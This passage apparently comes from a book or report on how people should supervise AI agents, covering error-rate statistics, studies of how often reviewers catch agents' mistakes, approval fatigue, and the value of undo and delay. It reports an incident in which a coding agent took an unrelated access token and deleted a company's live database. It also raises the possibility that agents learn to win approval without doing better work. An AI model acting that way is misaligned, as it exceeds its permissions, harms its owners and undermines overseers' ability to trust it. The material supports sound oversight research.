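None of these figures can be used directly as *p* in the break-even rule, because whether an error counts as a misjudgement depends on the task and on what the person wanted. Jiang and Colditz also caution that their results don't show how agents behave in real workplaces. Still, wrong results are common enough in tests that a supervisor has no reason to assume a new agent is 99% reliable on unfamiliar work. Anyone who records the outcome of every task they delegate, including the uneventful ones, will soon have a more relevant estimate.

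### Why a few large losses can dominate

Even a good estimate of the error rate is little help in estimating the average loss if a few errors are far more expensive than the rest. Suppose an agent makes a $50 mistake on 3% of its tasks and a $50,000 mistake, about the size of the accounting agent's bill, on one task in 1,000. Over 1,000 tasks, the expected total cost is $1,500 for the small mistakes and $50,000 for the large ones. The average loss is $51.50 per task, and 97% of it comes from the large mistakes.

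A supervisor who watched 1,000 of these tasks would have a 37% chance of seeing no large mistake. A supervisor who saw none would estimate the average loss at about $1.50 per task, which is 34 times too low. After 100 tasks, the chance of seeing none is 90%. Most people who use such an agent will therefore think that leaving it unsupervised costs little, until one of them suffers a large loss.

It is therefore better to estimate the largest plausible loss from what the agent is able to do than from what has gone wrong so far. The assigned task can be a poor guide to that loss. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system. It ran into a credential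 problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database.

In the four-task example, a bad internal note costs $20, assuming the agent writing it can do nothing worse. If the agent can also get hold of a credential for the live database, and does $100,000 of damage there while writing one note in 10,000, the expected loss per note rises from $1 to $11. Removing the credential would prevent the added loss. Reading the notes more carefully wouldn't, because the damage happens in the database.

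### How much track record justifies less checking?

Many supervisors start by checking everything and relax once the agent has done well for a while. How long "a while" should be depends on the cost of a mistake. The 3/*n* rule that Lijo applies gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate after *n* clean runs. If mistakes are independent, the bound is the error rate *p* at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

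(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Setting 3/*n* equal to *w*/(*αL*), the error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile, gives the number of clean runs a supervisor needs:

*n* = 3*αL*/*w*.

With the earlier values of *α* = 0.2 and *w* = $1, that is 0.6 clean runs for every dollar at stake.

| Task | Error rate below which checking can stop | Clean runs needed | Time at ten tasks a day |
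|---|---|---|---|
| Internal note | 25% | 12 | just over a day |
| Code edit on a branch | 2.5% | 120 | 12 working days |
| Email to a customer | 0.25% | 1,200 | about six months |
| Change to a live database | 0.005% | 60,000 | about 24 years |

Making an agent's mistakes less expensive is more practical than waiting 24 years to find out whether it can be trusted with a database. If a tested backup reduced the avoidable loss from $100,000 to $1,000, the supervisor would need 600 clean runs instead of 60,000.

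An agent good enough to leave alone can easily fail the 95% standard. One that gets 1% of code edits wrong is well below the 2.5% threshold but has only a 30% chance of completing 120 in a row without a mistake. An agent that makes one mistake can still pass, but the upper bound on its error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the supervisor needs to check about 190 edits in total.

A supervisor who cares only about the average cost can stop sooner. If all error rates seemed equally likely at the start, the expected rate after *n* clean runs is 1/(*n* + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. That rate falls below the thresholds after about 40 code edits, 400 emails or 20,000 database changes, a third of the numbers in the table. This standard seems reasonable for code edits, where a mistake costs $200. The stricter one makes more sense when a single mistake could seriously damage the business.

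Both calculations assume that the checks would have found any mistake. A reviewer who spends the recommended 3.5 minutes on each code edit catches only half of the mistakes, so 120 apparently clean edits show only that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 2.5% takes 240. The evidence is also weaker if the 120 edits came from 12 long sessions and each session tends to go either well or badly throughout. It is then closer to the evidence from 12 independent clean edits than from 120.

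The record also applies only to the agent and the kind of work that produced it. An agent's 1,200 error-free replies to delivery questions are weak evidence of how it would handle a customer threatening to sue. If emails with legal threats grow from 1% to 10% of the work, the overall error rate can rise sharply even though the agent hasn't changed.

Changes of model are harder to avoid. The PocketOS agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, and by July developers were using Opus 5. Six months of clean emails may come from a model that the agent no longer runs on. The new model may well be better on average, but the supervisor needs to know whether it makes fewer of the mistakes that cost money here. One sensible approach is to discount the old record. Someone who treats 1,200 clean emails from the old model as worth 300 from the new one would need another 900 clean emails from the new model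 to reach the same standard. The size of the discount is a judgement, but it should be larger if the new model also comes with new tools or permissions.

Waiting for the agent to learn on the job doesn't help much either. In the study by Jiang and Colditz, wrong or missing answers fell only from 31% in the first ten tasks to 29% in the last ten. Over the same period, agents became less likely to inspect the data before choosing a method, with the rate dropping from 83% of tasks to 68%. When two agents built on the same model attempted the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs, so even success on a task doesn't guarantee success on the next attempt at it.

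## How well do people catch agents' mistakes?

Claude Code users accept 93% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic. They may well be clicking "approve" without reading, but the rate could also be this high because most prompts propose something harmless.

If 1% of prompts propose a misjudgement, a flawless reviewer would accept 99% of them. In general,

acceptance rate = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) + *p* × (1 − *d*),

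where, as before, *p* is the chance of a misjudgement, *f* the share of harmless actions refused and *d* the detection rate. When *p* is 1%, a reviewer who catches 90% of misjudgements and refuses 6.2% of harmless actions accepts 93% of prompts. So does a reviewer who refuses 7% of prompts at random, and who therefore catches only 7% of misjudgements. Harmless prompts make up nearly all of the total, so the acceptance rate reveals almost nothing about *d*.

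People catch some of agents' misjudgements. Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or the problem came to light afterwards. The collection can't give a detection rate, because it leaves out misjudgements that nobody noticed. Measuring that rate requires knowing in advance which actions are bad, which usually means running an experiment.

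### Approving one action at a time

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and several steps later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself shows that sending the file would break the restriction.

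Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions caught | Harmless actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Description and exact details | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

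People who saw only the short description approved 92% of harmless actions and 55% of unsafe ones. If they behaved the same way when 1% of actions were unsafe, they would approve about 91% of all prompts. People could therefore approve prompts at a rate close to that of Claude Code's users and still miss more than half of the unsafe actions. Claude Code's users may do better, since they are often programmers who know the project and can see the command.

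Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether spelling out the combined effect helped further. After adjustment, people who saw it spelled out approved unsafe actions 7.9 percentage points less often than people who saw the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions.

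If reading time costs $1 a minute, the fullest display costs 28 cents more per decision than the short description and catches 31 more of every 100 misjudgements. Leaving aside the extra refusals, it pays for itself when the expected loss per prompt is above about 90 cents. The expected loss from a change to a live database is easily that high, but the loss from a request to run some tests probably isn't.

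In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action spent about eight seconds on each one. They allowed 94% of the required actions and 40% of the overreaching ones.

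Some approvals were not mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate for overreach falls to 32%. Someone who reads that the assistant is about to add $12 of travel insurance, and likes the idea, has also made an informed choice. It is harder to explain why 12 people let it permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to remove.

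Showing people fewer prompts did not make them stricter. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had picked out for review, including all seven overreaching ones, and approved 46% of the overreach. The six-point gap between the groups is small enough to be chance. A third group first wrote rules for what the assistant could do, what it should ask about and what it must never do. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable than one between fully randomised groups.

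### Checking finished work

A person who reviews an agent's finished work has more time and more evidence, but also more to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company checked a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They had about five minutes for each answer. They checked some with the usual log of steps and screenshots, and others with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

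People judged 73% of answers correctly with the usual log and 77% with the new display. Accepting every answer would have scored 50%. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display, and that the small improvement came from no longer rejecting right answers. When people spotted an error, they did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the log. Some justified a wrong verdict by saying the agent's plan looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result, because the agent can still misread a page while carrying it out.

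*Looks Fine to Me*, a study of 36 people, shows more precisely where checking fails. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent got two right, made a visible error in two and left a silent defect in the other two, where the code was wrong but still passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in their instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

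They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond the mandatory checks, but often what they did couldn't have revealed the defect. One function was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might show nothing wrong. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, since the balance should be zero.

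The 43 failures break down as follows:

- In 29, the participant never tested for a risk specific to the task.
- In 5, the participant tested for a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered.
- In 5, the participant produced evidence of the defect and misread it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

So most of the failures came from not thinking of what might be wrong. Participants' sense of how thorough they had been was a better guide to whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they caught, and only one said the opposite. A reviewer judging whether a check was good enough should therefore ask what it could have revealed rather than how sure they feel.

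Feedback may help too. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. They then fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before, but aimed them better. Some of the gain could come from practice, since every participant got the feedback.

We can use these results to roughly test the detection curve in the worked example, which assumed an *α* of 0.2. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants caught 54% of wrong answers in about four minutes, which corresponds to an *α* of 0.18 to 0.2. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of silent defects in tasks that took just under eight minutes on average, which corresponds to an *α* of about 0.065. Their true value is probably somewhat higher, because they spent part of that time getting the agent to write the code and repairing any defect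 they found.

At 0.065, reading the code edit in the worked example is no longer worthwhile, because the first minute would cost $1 and prevent about 65 cents of loss. The best check of the database change would grow from 26.5 minutes to 64 and leave $15 of expected loss instead of $5. A single average can't show whether detection follows this curve, but it shows how much the answer depends on the kind of mistake.

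Even within the Python study, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% of those in another task. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. A supervisor using the break-even rule therefore needs a separate estimate of the detection rate for each kind of mistake.

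### Divided attention and rare mistakes

In a 2010 review of research on how people monitor automated systems, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people become complacent mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices were susceptible, and simple practice didn't eliminate the complacency. This is a problem for people who supervise AI agents, because much of the benefit of delegating a task is being free to do something else.

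Research with agents points the same way but has not measured the size of the effect. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants said they switched between an agent's written plan and a live view of its actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people each ran three web tasks at once. Ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass ended with a wrong answer. The study had no comparison group working on one task at a time, so divided attention may not have been the cause. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on.

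A run of successes can also make people less watchful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the result needs a larger study before anyone relies on it.

People are also more likely to miss something they're searching for when it seldom appears, as Jeremy Wolfe and other vision researchers found. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among data labellers, who missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one experiment where 10% of items were targets, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets.

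Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but a majority vote doesn't help when each reviewer misses more than half of an agent's misjudgements. If three independent reviewers each miss 55%, a majority vote misses 57%. Letting any one of them stop an action would cut the misses to 17%, but if each reviewer also refused 10% of harmless actions, the group would refuse 27%.

None of the agent experiments described here made misjudgements rare. Misjudgements made up half of the actions in Hossain's study and 39% in Yan's, whereas a real user may encounter one in every hundred prompts or fewer. If rarity affects supervisors as it affects labellers, they catch a smaller share at work than in these experiments. But they may instead catch a larger share, because they know their own projects better than a researcher's scenario and have more to lose. One participant in *Looks Fine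 to Me* admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

Testing this directly would take a very large study. Measuring a detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 misjudgements. If misjudgements occur in 1% of prompts, a study would need about 10,000 decisions, and Hossain's had 960. An employer can get an answer sooner by planting known mistakes, a method that a later chapter covers.

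### Can too many approvals make an agent less safe?

If approval fatigue sets in, an extra prompt takes time to answer and can also make reviewers less careful with later ones. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan deliberately included many hard cases and labelled 83 of the actions dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or should never run.

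The simulation works as follows.

1. A software guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100.
2. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically. The guard escalates the rest to a person.
3. The person catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a limit, *C*, which is their capacity. After that, each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%.
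4. A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run or the tired reviewer approves it.

In symbols, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at review number *ℓ* is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every mistake in the first 25 actions, 50% at the fiftieth and 20% from the sixty-fifth onward. Escalating everything means 125 reviews, so the reviewer works at the 20% rate for almost half of them. Turan then lowered the share of actions the guard escalated and looked for the safest setting.

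| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating fewer actions is safer here, even though the guard lets some dangerous ones run. An extra prompt near the start moves every later prompt one place down the queue. If the queue is long enough to exhaust the reviewer, the reviewer becomes two percentage points less reliable on each of 40 later prompts. If all 40 involved dangerous actions, the reviewer would catch 0.8 fewer of them on average. The extra prompt is therefore worthwhile only if its action is more than 80% as likely to be dangerous as the average action among those 40.

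The same reasoning applies to other fatigue curves. The 80% threshold is the total fall in reliability, from 100% to 20%. If tired reviewers' reliability fell only to 80%, an extra prompt would be worthwhile for any action at least a fifth as likely to be dangerous as the average. Mild fatigue therefore justifies skipping review of only the safest actions. If the reviewer had a capacity of 125, escalating everything would let nothing through.

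All of this depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not measure. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study to fit the curve to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer never takes a break and goes from perfect to nearly useless in 40 reviews. A real reviewer would probably recover overnight, or even over lunch.

The experiments with people don't show how detection changes as reviewers tire. Hossain's participants made 12 decisions and Yan's at most 18, too few to tire most people, and in *Looks Fine to Me* detection improved in the second half. But fresh reviewers in Hossain's study missed between a quarter and more than half of unsafe actions. Turan's assumed curve therefore starts with too few misses, which makes its estimates of the share let through too low. Turan accepts that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

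Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. It labeled 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. Real people may disagree more or less than this, but some of the apparent misses in any of these studies will be differences of opinion.

### Do supervisors lose the skill to supervise?

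Supervisors can recover from fatigue by resting, but they may find it harder to regain a lost skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating the routine part of a job leaves people to deal with the failures while taking away the practice that prepared them to do so. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the same is now happening to people who supervise AI agents.

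Mitchell and colleagues argue that a developer who delegates programming gets less practice working through problems, becomes less able to judge the agent's code and falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Companies may then use the developer's approvals as feedback when they train the next model. If tired or unskilled reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could produce agents that are better at winning approval without being better at the work. They present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

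Their position paper reviews other research to make its case and doesn't report a new experiment. The evidence they cite includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration, studies of people who rely too heavily on chatbots, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence makes the concern plausible, but none of it measures how many mistakes people catch before and after a year of supervising agents, which would be the direct test.

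In *Looks Fine to Me*, self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Skill therefore seems to matter a good deal, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. It offers less support for the claim that using agents erodes that skill, because people with more experience of agents did neither better nor worse at fixing defects. If the erosion were fast and severe, heavy users should have done worse, unless they were better programmers to begin with. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

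Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the companies that build agents and those that use them. A reviewer could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation or, before approving a consequential step, answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. The agent could group related actions for the reviewer to check together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do some of the work without AI. They could also watch for warning signs, such as review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same.

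Some of these remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and a few are new proposals. Mitchell and colleagues do not test any of them on people who supervise agents. They also acknowledge that tracking reviewers is workplace surveillance, that people may try to score well on the measure rather than review well, and that early evidence suggests users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

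They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, so its supervisor has to follow a whole plan as it unfolds. That explains why supervising is harder, but not why people couldn't get better at it. The improvement between rounds in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that they can, at least when someone tells them what they missed, though outside an experiment they may never find out.

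Better explanations and logs may not be enough to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they would help, but warn that explanations can also increase misplaced trust. Grunde-McLaughlin's results support this warning, since the improved display did not help people catch more mistakes and made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

Maintaining a skill also takes time. Programming without AI for half a day a month costs $240 at $60 an hour, minus the value of the code written. Suppose this kept a reviewer at the advanced level, catching 57% of defects instead of 39%. For code edits with an expected loss of $10, that would prevent $1.80 of loss per edit, so the practice would pay for itself at about 133 edits a month. A team's main reviewer might well check that many, but someone who checks a few a week would not. Nobody has yet shown how much practice is needed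 to maintain the skill.

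## How should attention be divided among tasks of different risk and reversibility?

The four tasks in the worked example are worth about 40 minutes of checking in total, if the supervisor can always find another minute for $1. Many people can't. A supervisor with 20 minutes before a meeting has to leave something unchecked, and can't use the single-task formula to decide what.

### Dividing a fixed number of minutes

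Bernard Koopman, whose search theory supplied the detection curve, also studied how to divide limited effort between two related tasks to get the best overall result (*The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, 1953).

The best division gives each minute to the task where it prevents the most expected loss. As in the single-task case, the rate at which checking prevents loss falls with each minute, so at some point a minute on another task does more good. If two tasks under review had different rates, moving a little time from the lower to the higher would reduce the total loss. The best division therefore leaves every checked task at the same rate, *λ*:

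*αpL* × e^(−*αs*) = *λ*.

The shadow price of attention, *λ*, is the loss that one more minute of attention would prevent. A task gets no time if its first minute of checking would prevent a loss smaller than *λ*. The time for each checked task follows from the single-task formula, with *λ* in place of the ordinary cost of a minute.

In the example, checking initially prevents $200 of loss a minute on the database change, $8 on the email, $2 on the code edit and 20 cents on the note. The person should therefore check only the database change for the first 16 minutes, until its rate has fallen to $8. They should then split their time equally between the database change and the email until the 30-minute mark, when both rates have fallen to $2, and start checking the code edit as well. After about 40 minutes, another minute of checking would prevent only $1 of loss, which is what the person's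 time is worth elsewhere, so they should stop.

| Minutes available | Code edit | Email | Database change | Expected loss left | Shadow price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | $186 | $27.07 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 | 18 | $65 | $5.42 |
| 30 | 0 | 7 | 23 | $31 | $2.00 |
| 40.4 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 26.5 | $16 | $1.00 |

The note never gets a look. It would need a budget of more than 64 minutes.

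Spreading the same 40 minutes evenly leaves about $140 of expected loss instead of $16, because 30 of those minutes go to tasks that carry 5% of the risk. With 20 minutes, an even split leaves an expected loss of $387 instead of $65.

Ranking the tasks correctly matters much more than finding the exact split. Putting all 20 minutes into the database change leaves $69, only $4 more than the best division. Someone who divides the time in the mistaken belief that the database change is ten times safer than it is leaves $109, which is $44 more than the best division but still far less than treating every task alike. Simple shortcuts do worse relative to the best division when there is more time to divide. With 40 minutes, putting everything into the database change leaves $51, more than three times the minimum.

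With a budget of 20 minutes, the shadow price *λ* is $5.42, which is the loss that another minute of review would prevent. That minute costs the person $1, so they should find more time if they can. Doubling the budget would cost about $20 and prevent $49 of loss. If they can't find more time, they should treat each minute as costing $5.42 when they decide whether to let agents interrupt them with questions. The shadow price also sets a cutoff, since a task is worth checking only if its expected loss is above *λ*/*α*, which is $5 for someone with plenty of time and $27 for someone with 20 minutes.

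de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, noted that the exponential detection curve suits many military searches but has definite drawbacks elsewhere, and extended Koopman's theory. The principle of equal rates works for any curve on which each minute finds less than the one before. It fails when a short look is useless, since two minutes on the email might then achieve nothing.

### When other work is waiting

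A reviewer may face a queue of tasks that grows while they read, rather than having a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this case with the same kind of detection curve. It derives the same cutoff and logarithmic rule, except that each minute of review is weighed against the delay it causes for the tasks still waiting.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, risky drafts become more common and the review queue grows. The price of attention triples, and reviewers go from checking drafts with more than an 11% chance of error to checking only those with at least a 33% chance. They let more doubtful work through just when there is more of it, but this is the best they can do with the capacity they have. An employer who dislikes the result has to add reviewers, slow the agents down or make the work easier to check.

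Delay also matters when several agents wait for one person. Wang and colleagues define the price of shared attention as the extra cost of two tasks sharing one person compared with each having their own. If both tasks need the person and neither can progress in the meantime, the person should first serve the one whose delay would cost more. Suppose each answer takes five minutes, and waiting costs $3 a minute for the database change and 50 cents a minute for the email. The price of sharing is $2.50 if the email waits while the person answers the database question, but $15 if the order is reversed.

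### Where a look can change something

A reviewer should sometimes start with a task that has a smaller expected loss, because *α* can vary between tasks too. If a migration script is so long and unfamiliar that the reviewer's *α* is 0.005 instead of 0.2, checking it prevents only $5 of loss a minute at first. The reviewer should then check the email first, even though its expected loss is a twenty-fifth of the script's.

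Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a way to rank answers for review. It multiplies the estimated chance that an answer is wrong by how fixable the error is and how much it matters, then divides by the cost of review. They applied it to 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which they had deliberately made wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone selected about 142 wrong answers, and the new ranking selected 144. But the available evidence could correct only 43 of the errors selected by risk alone, compared with 102 under the new ranking.

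No people took part, and Park and colleagues set the fixability scores themselves. The new ranking also left more serious errors unreviewed. For example, answers that overstated the scope of a claim are hard to correct, so the ranking sent none of them for review. Fixability matters a good deal when somebody has to repair finished work, but it matters less to someone approving an agent's actions, who can refuse a bad one without knowing how to fix it.

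*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a score estimated how much a human reader's input would improve each decision. Under one set of payoffs, this score beat a ranking based on how close the model's own choice had been, at every review budget from 5% to 50% of cases. It had no systematic advantage under payoffs designed as a negative control. A supervisor can apply the same idea without computing a score, by skipping the log when they would approve the action whatever it showed.

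Some checks are worth starting only if there is time to finish them. Testing a change on a copy of the database, for example, may take a full 12 minutes. Park and colleagues point out that choosing checks by value per minute can then go wrong. Suppose a reviewer has 20 minutes, and one 12-minute check would prevent $120 of loss while two 10-minute checks would prevent $90 each. The 12-minute check prevents the most loss per minute, at $10 compared with $9, but it leaves too little time for either of the others. Doing the two 10-minute checks instead would prevent $180.

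### What is an undo worth?

The $100,000 loss from a bad database change assumes that nobody can reverse it. If someone can, the loss has three parts:

*L* = cost of undoing + (damage per hour × hours until discovery) + harm that no undo reaches.

Suppose the agent takes a snapshot of the database before each change. If a change goes wrong, restoring the snapshot takes $200 of work, wrong data costs the business $300 an hour for the four hours before somebody notices, and customers who have already acted on the wrong figures lose $600. A bad change then costs $2,000 in total, and the expected loss per change falls from $1,000 to $20. The best length for a check falls from 26.5 minutes to 6.9, and the combined cost of time and remaining risk falls from $31.49 to $11.93. The snapshot is therefore worth up to $19.56 per change. All of this saving comes from spending less time on checks, since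 the best check leaves $5 of expected loss with or without the snapshot.

The snapshot is worth even more to a person who is short of time. When they have 20 minutes for all four tasks, it reduces the expected loss from $65 to $17, almost as low as with 40 minutes and no snapshot. The shadow price of attention falls from $5.42 to $1.05 a minute.

Slow discovery can remove much of the snapshot's benefit. If nobody notices the wrong data for two days, the loss is $15,200, the best check takes 17 minutes and the snapshot is worth only $9.42. An alarm that reliably cut the delay to four hours would be worth another $10 per change.

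The ability to undo an action is also easy to overrate. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone recorded that state in full, the person or agent restoring it already has the authority to do so without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A log of past values may meet the first condition but not the others.

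They then tried some everyday undo methods on small test cases:

- Restoring a saved copy of a file erased whatever a colleague had added since. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work if it was in a different paragraph, but edits to the same line needed a person to sort them out.
- Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.
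- Undoing a Git commit made halfway through a merge brought the files back but lost the record that a merge was in progress.

The file test shows why an edit becomes harder to undo with time. A minute after the agent's edit, restoring the saved copy reverses it completely, but a day later, restoring that copy may also erase a colleague's work, so somebody has to separate the good changes from the bad.

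Researchers have proposed several ways to score reversibility. *POLAR* (2026) gives full credit to an action with an exact inverse. An action that people can only compensate for gets less credit, depending on what the compensation leaves out, and an effect on the outside world gets none. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a reversibility ratio for a whole task. The ratio depends on the agent's tools, so a supervisor can know it before the work starts. Such a ratio gives a quick warning, but it can mislead if it counts actions without weighting them by expected loss. In the example, two of the four tasks are easy to undo, but they account for only $11 of the $1,051 of expected loss.

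### The value of waiting

Some actions can't be made reversible but can be delayed. Suppose an agent wants to delete a large file. Deleting it would save $100 in storage, but there is a 2% chance that somebody needs the file, in which case losing it would cost $10,000. Deleting it now is worth $100 − 0.02 × $10,000 = −$100 on average, so a supervisor who had to decide today would keep it.

Suppose instead that waiting a week costs $5 and reveals whether anyone needs the file. The agent then deletes the file only if nobody needs it, so waiting is worth 0.98 × $100 − $5 = $93.

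Economists call this gain quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published the same insight that year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. If the government leaves the forest standing this year, it can still clear it next year, when people may know more about what lives there, but if it clears the forest now, it can't restore it next year. The chapter defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus that of the best choice available now. For the file, the best choice now is to keep it for good, which is worth nothing, so the quasi-option value is $93.

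The argument applies even if the owner isn't cautious, because it uses only average gains and losses. Waiting can also be the better choice when deleting the file now would be worthwhile. If the chance that someone needs the file were 0.5%, deleting it now would be worth $50 on average, while waiting would be worth $94.50. Deleting at once is better only when the chance is below about one in 2,000.

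Waiting has value only if someone learns something from it. If the week would expose only 80% of the cases in which someone needs the file, the value of waiting falls to $53.40. If it would expose only half, deleting the file afterwards would still lose money on average, so the supervisor should keep it and save the $5. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone acts. Some information comes only from acting. A company can't learn how customers will respond to an apology by delaying it, but it can send the apology to five of them before sending it to 5,000.

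Waiting can also do lasting damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids sunk costs but allows warming that can't be reversed. An agent that delays a security update for a week to learn more about it leaves the system open to attack in the meantime.

Economists have argued about how far the 1974 result extends. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, describe it as established for all-or-nothing choices, which include deleting a file or sending an email. Earlier papers suggested that it often fails when the choice is how much to do, but Narain and colleagues argue that it holds widely for these choices too, with two rather special exceptions.

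Asking can be better than waiting if somebody already knows the answer. A one-minute question to the file's owner makes the decision worth $98 − $1 = $97, compared with $93 from waiting. But for a supervisor whose minutes are worth $5.42 each, asking is worth $92.58, so waiting is slightly better. Waiting is therefore most useful to people with little attention to spare.

### A policy for four cases

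Managers know a version of these ideas from Jeff Bezos's 2015 letter to Amazon shareholders. Bezos called consequential decisions that are nearly impossible to reverse "one-way doors" and said they need slow deliberation. He said most decisions are reversible "two-way doors", which individuals or small groups should make quickly. He worried that large organisations apply the slow process to everything. He mentioned the opposite mistake, making irreversible decisions too quickly, only in a footnote, where he wrote that companies that habitually make it "go extinct before they get large".

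An agent's supervisor can check too much, by requiring approval for every file edit, or too little, by letting the agent send anything without review. Tasks fall into four groups, depending on whether they are reversible and whether the stakes are high or low.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Proceed | Delay, or apply a fixed rule |
| **High stakes** | Proceed, then review a sample soon afterwards | Ask first |

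For actions that are easy to undo, the cutoff *λ*/*α*, which is $5 or $27 in the example, is a sensible line between low and high stakes. For actions that are hard to undo, the supervisor should also consider the largest plausible loss.

The internal note is cheap and easy to fix, so the agent should simply write it.

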